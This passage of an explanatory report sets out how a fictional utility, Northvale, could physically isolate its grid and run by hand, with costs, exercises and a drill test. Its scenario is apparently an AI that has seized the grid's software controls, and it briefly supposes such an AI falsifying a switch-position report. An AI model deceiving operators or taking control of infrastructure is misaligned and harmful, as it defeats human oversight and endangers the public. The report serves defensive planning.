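A hard-wired trip switch that also cuts the supply to the closing coil would let a crew open a breaker and keep it open without relying on software. In a new substation, this adds a switch and some cable to a large project. In a working digital substation, engineers have to design the circuit, take the line out of service and test everything, so the work is cheapest during planned maintenance. An intruder in the building can also use the switch, so it needs a locked cover and an alarm.

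A mechanical selector has even fewer drawbacks, as long as it leaves the protective relays able to trip. The most likely problem is that someone leaves the selector in Local after maintenance and the control room can't operate the breaker in the next storm. A contact that reports the selector's position would reveal this mistake. An AI could falsify the report, but the selector would still work.

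Reducing the number of boundary points saves the most labour for data links. The Northvale utility with 40 substations could send its transformer readings over its own fibre instead of through the manufacturer's modems. If it also gave up its mobile backup links, its 64 outside connections would fall to 12, all at the two control centres. With a 98% chance of finding each connection, the chance of finding them all would rise from 27% to 78%. But a substation would then lose contact whenever both its fibres failed. Removing power ties is usually less worthwhile, because Northvale would depend more on the remaining lines every day.

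Keeping two people on duty around the clock at each of the six boundary substations would take 2,016 hours of work a week, or about 50 full-time jobs. At an assumed $150,000 a year per job, that would cost about $7.5 million a year. Putting people on call who live near the substations and do other work would be much cheaper. If this cut the drive from 40 minutes to 10, the estimated time to isolate all six sites would fall from two hours to an hour and a half. Keeping 12 people on call at a time, with each person on call one week in four, would take 48 people.

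Keeping plans on paper takes little besides the time to update them. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* advises water companies to store an offline hard copy of their plans.

For a utility with little money, the trip switches and selectors at the boundary substations are probably the best purchase, since they are needed at only a few sites and require no extra staff.

### Analogue backups and the Idaho method

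The idea of keeping some controls free of software gained support from the 2015 attack in Ukraine, where crews could still work old switchgear by hand. In a paper from that year, *The Case for Simplicity in Energy Infrastructure*, Michael Assante of SANS, Tim Roxey of NERC and Andy Bochman of Idaho National Laboratory called for more people and more non-programmable backup controls on the most vital parts of the grid, according to E&E News. One of them remembered a worker called Fred, who slept at the substation and changed a setting whenever someone told him to.

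The Securing Energy Infrastructure Act proposed $11.5 million for national laboratories to study "analog and nondigital" controls and report back in two years. Congress passed a version in December 2019 as part of the annual defence bill. That version set up a voluntary pilot programme and a working group, but didn't require utilities to install anything.

Idaho National Laboratory has a broader method called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. It starts from the worst outcomes and works back to the equipment, in four steps. For Northvale they might go like this:

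1. The utility lists the events it could hardly recover from, without asking how likely they are. One is a tie breaker closing while the islanded region is out of step with the outside grid, which could wreck a generator.
2. Engineers trace everything that event depends on, including relays, wiring, vendors, staff and documents.
3. They take the attacker's side and work out what access and information it would need.
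4. They change the design so that the event can't happen through software, or does much less harm.

In this case the change could be an electromechanical relay in the breaker's closing circuit, which completes the circuit only when the voltages on the two sides match. SCADA commands cannot override it. Without this check, the breaker could connect equipment out of step, which is how the laboratory badly damaged a diesel generator in a 2007 test.

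The method helps a utility decide where an analogue device is worth having. But it covers only the disasters the team thinks of, and there doesn't seem to be a public comparison of utilities that used it and utilities that didn't.

### The case against

Some security specialists think this effort is misdirected. Cris Thomas of Tenable, a security company, told E&E News that pursuing manual operation at the expense of cyberdefence was "a step backward". He preferred better patches and secure coding. Eric Spiegel, then head of Siemens USA, said a smarter grid would help prevent blackouts, but accepted that it also gives attackers more ways in.

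Utilities have good reasons to keep their digital equipment. Modern relays report many of their own faults, while an old electromechanical relay can drift out of adjustment without anyone noticing until a test. Remote switching also keeps people away from equipment that might fail. A utility can add a hard-wired trip without giving up much speed or safety, because the trip can sit beside the digital controls and do nothing until a crew needs it.

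Distance is a harder problem. Marty Edwards, who directed the US government's industrial cyber response team, said manual control is easier to maintain in one small region than across several states. This is a serious objection to running a whole grid by hand, as the figure of 220,000 people a day to staff all US substations suggests, but a much weaker objection to opening a boundary with six substations.

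The sceptics' best evidence is about skills. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports a SANS survey of 696 people who work with industrial control systems. Only 15% said their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours without central control. Another 34% said they were partly capable, and 40% didn't know. Losing one or two veteran employees would delay the response or create severe operational risk at 68% of their organisations.

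The security chiefs in the survey were far more confident. All of them expected their plants to survive a complete compromise of the office systems, and 62% expected to do so by running temporarily on manual controls. This sample was smaller, the survey wasn't only about electricity, and the two groups answered somewhat different questions. Even so, it is worrying that so many of the people who would do the work don't know whether they could.

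Practice may help organisations recover faster. Among those that test their resilience plans at least once a year and have fully included industrial cyber resilience in their continuity plans, 46% thought they could restore their most critical site within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These are self-assessments, and companies that test more may also be better run in other ways.

Rarely used staff are expensive if they do nothing else, as the $7.5 million figure shows. But utilities already need people who can switch by hand for repairs and storms, so the extra cost of an on-call rota is mostly standby pay and a few days of practice a year, plus any maintenance those days displace.

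### What exercises have shown

DARPA's RADICS trials on Plum Island, where teams tried to restart a blacked-out grid during a cyberattack, are probably still the hardest publicly reported test of working without trusted controls. But the teams were trying to close breakers to restore power, and none of the public accounts describes a crew holding a breaker open while software tried to close it.

The US Department of Energy funds a similar exercise called Liberty Eclipse. *Does practice make perfect?* (2024), an Idaho National Laboratory presentation, describes utilities of all sizes restoring an isolated power system on an island in New York while a team attacks it. It says the pressure of such an event exposes gaps in carrying out even the best plans. It adds that these exercises need an island because few grid operators would allow a simulated attack on a live system.

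GridEx, which NERC runs every two years, reaches far more people but is mostly a desk exercise. Participants respond to messages about an invented attack and normally don't operate real breakers. NERC's *GridEx VII Report Highlights Further Action to Enhance Grid Resilience* reports more than 15,000 participants from about 250 organisations over two days in November 2023. The scenario for senior executives was severe enough to make them consider a complete loss of the data links between control centres. According to the American Public Power Association, this led to a recommendation that the industry evaluate ways to maintain "basic grid operation using minimal data and manual methods."

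The next round, in November 2025, drew more than 370 organisations, according to the American Public Power Association (2025). RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) says the scenario included a sporting event, drones and military threats. Utility Dive noted growing concern among utilities about protecting equipment from drones, which matters because a crew can't isolate equipment by hand in a yard that is under attack. No public figure from either round seems to show how many participants could have opened their boundary breakers by hand, or how fast.

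Exercises can also leave out the people who would do the switching. In the SANS survey, leaders said that 83% of their desk exercises on industrial systems required the office IT security team, while only 58% required plant managers and frontline engineers and operators.

Small utilities can start more cheaply with GridEx-in-a-Box, which MRO, a regional reliability body, describes as a cut-down kit with one physical and one cyber scenario. A cooperative could add a question about who would drive to the substation if its only authorised switcher were on holiday.

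CISA officials now urge operators to test properly. In MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing*, CISA control-systems specialist Matthew Rogers says that "if you haven't tested it, you don't really know if it's going to work". He suggests starting small, such as by checking whether staff can reach each other by backup methods, but warns that short, separate tests can mislead.

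Utilities could do a lot of this during ordinary maintenance. When a tie line is already due to come out of service, the crew can take it out by the manual procedure, using paper orders and without SCADA. Northvale might be able to test all three lines this way within a year or two, at little extra cost.

A whole region can also leave a live grid deliberately. In February 2025, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania disconnected from the Russian and Belarusian grid, ran on their own for about a day, and then joined the continental European grid. They had prepared for years, their control rooms worked normally, and they kept direct-current links to Finland and Sweden. This was much easier than isolating a grid while an AI holds its controls, but it shows that a planned separation doesn't have to cause a blackout.

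### Running the region afterwards

If Northvale has to open its power ties as well as cut its data links, it needs to match its own generation to its demand throughout the isolation.

Even with its power stations producing 430 MW, the region is 70 MW short of the 500 MW its customers use, so some of them have to be off at any time. If the cuts are shared equally, everyone loses power for about three hours and 20 minutes a day. If hospitals, water pumps and other vital users need 100 MW and never lose supply, everyone else loses power for a little over four hours a day.

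Rotating these cuts by hand takes a lot of labor. Suppose each feeder carries 5 MW, so 14 are off at a time, and crews swap them every four hours. That makes 168 switching operations a day. If each takes an hour including the drive, the region needs 14 two-person crews a day on 12-hour shifts. Feeders that have been off for hours also draw more power than usual when they are switched back on, because heaters and fridges all start together. Asking one or two large factories to shut down for the duration would be far simpler.

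Operators also have to hold the island's frequency steady. One power station could adjust its output continuously while the others run at fixed levels that operators agree by phone or radio. Engineers should check the underfrequency relays before the last tie opens, because the island will then have no outside power to replace the output of a failed generator.

Vendors may be unreachable for the whole isolation period. In the SANS survey, 58% of respondents said they would be down within a year if their main automation vendor disappeared, and only 10% said they could operate indefinitely. A three-month isolation is shorter than that, but it can still cause problems early on if software has to contact a licensing server before it will restart. According to POWER's *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift*, there is likely to be a large gap between CISA's aims and current practice at utilities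 whose SCADA connects to the cloud or whose vendors manage their relays. CISA has asked equipment makers to remove such barriers. Utilities would do well to require this in their contracts, since vendors aren't obliged to comply with CISA's request.

Rebuilding devices may take the longest. The Australian agency advises preparing for this because malicious software may act before isolation or be set to start after it, and because the usual backups may no longer be trustworthy. It recommends keeping tested offline copies of firmware and settings, and placing spare equipment where crews can get it quickly. A utility should keep copies of several ages. The attackers in Ukraine had probably had access for more than six months, so a backup from the month before the attack might have included their changes.

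Suppose the Northvale utility has 20 digital devices at each of its 40 substations, 800 in all, and a team needs two hours to replace or reload one and test it. Ten teams working eight hours a day would finish in 20 working days. That estimate leaves out driving, failed tests and missing spares, so three months is a sensible target. Crews also can't take every relay out at once, because the lines still need protection during the work.

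### A test a judge could apply

A company can claim to be ready for manual isolation without having to prove it. The table sets out a test for Northvale. A judge from outside the utility chooses the day and gives no warning, within a season when demand on mild nights falls below what local power stations can supply.

| Part of the test | Requirement | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Power sites | Crews open and lock both ends of the three tie lines, at six substations | One line stays closed, or the judge finds a fourth |
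| Data sites | Crews unplug all 64 outside connections at the utility's 42 sites | A test message gets through in either direction |
| People | The judge draws two authorised people per substation, and separate crews for the cables, from that day's rota | A crew needs help from anyone else |
| Time | The ties are secure within 3 hours of the alarm, and the data links within 6 | Any site is late |
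| Systems off | Crews and dispatchers work without SCADA, the office network, company mobile phones, card readers, navigation or electronic work orders | Anyone uses one of them |
| False orders | The judge's team imitates dispatchers and crews | Anyone acts on a forged order or report |
| Holding | The ties stay open for 4 hours and the data links for 48 | Anything reconnects |
| Service | Vital customers get their agreed megawatts throughout | Any of them falls short |

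The three hours include 60 minutes to mobilise, 40 to drive, 75 at the substation and five spare. Ten crews would take an estimated six hours to visit 42 sites. The neighbouring grids have to take part because they own the far ends of the tie lines, and their crews are subject to the same rules.

Drawing names from the rota matters because many organisations depend on one or two veterans. A utility that can complete the test only when its best switchman is on duty should fail, though it will have learned something useful about its staffing.

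A drill can't actually shut off SCADA across a live region, so a separate safety team would keep it running in a closed room, watch the grid, and step in if something went wrong. The relays would stay in service. Operators would bring the flow on the ties close to zero before the last one opened. The judge's team would send close commands to the breakers only after the crews had locked the disconnectors open, so that closing a breaker would connect nothing.

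A crew that opens a disconnector without confirming that its breaker is open fails the test immediately, however fast it worked. If a real fault interrupts the test, the judge records no result and picks another day.

One pass is weak evidence. A utility that would succeed only half the time has an even chance of passing one test, but only a one in eight chance of passing three in a row. The judge should therefore come back every year and draw different crews.
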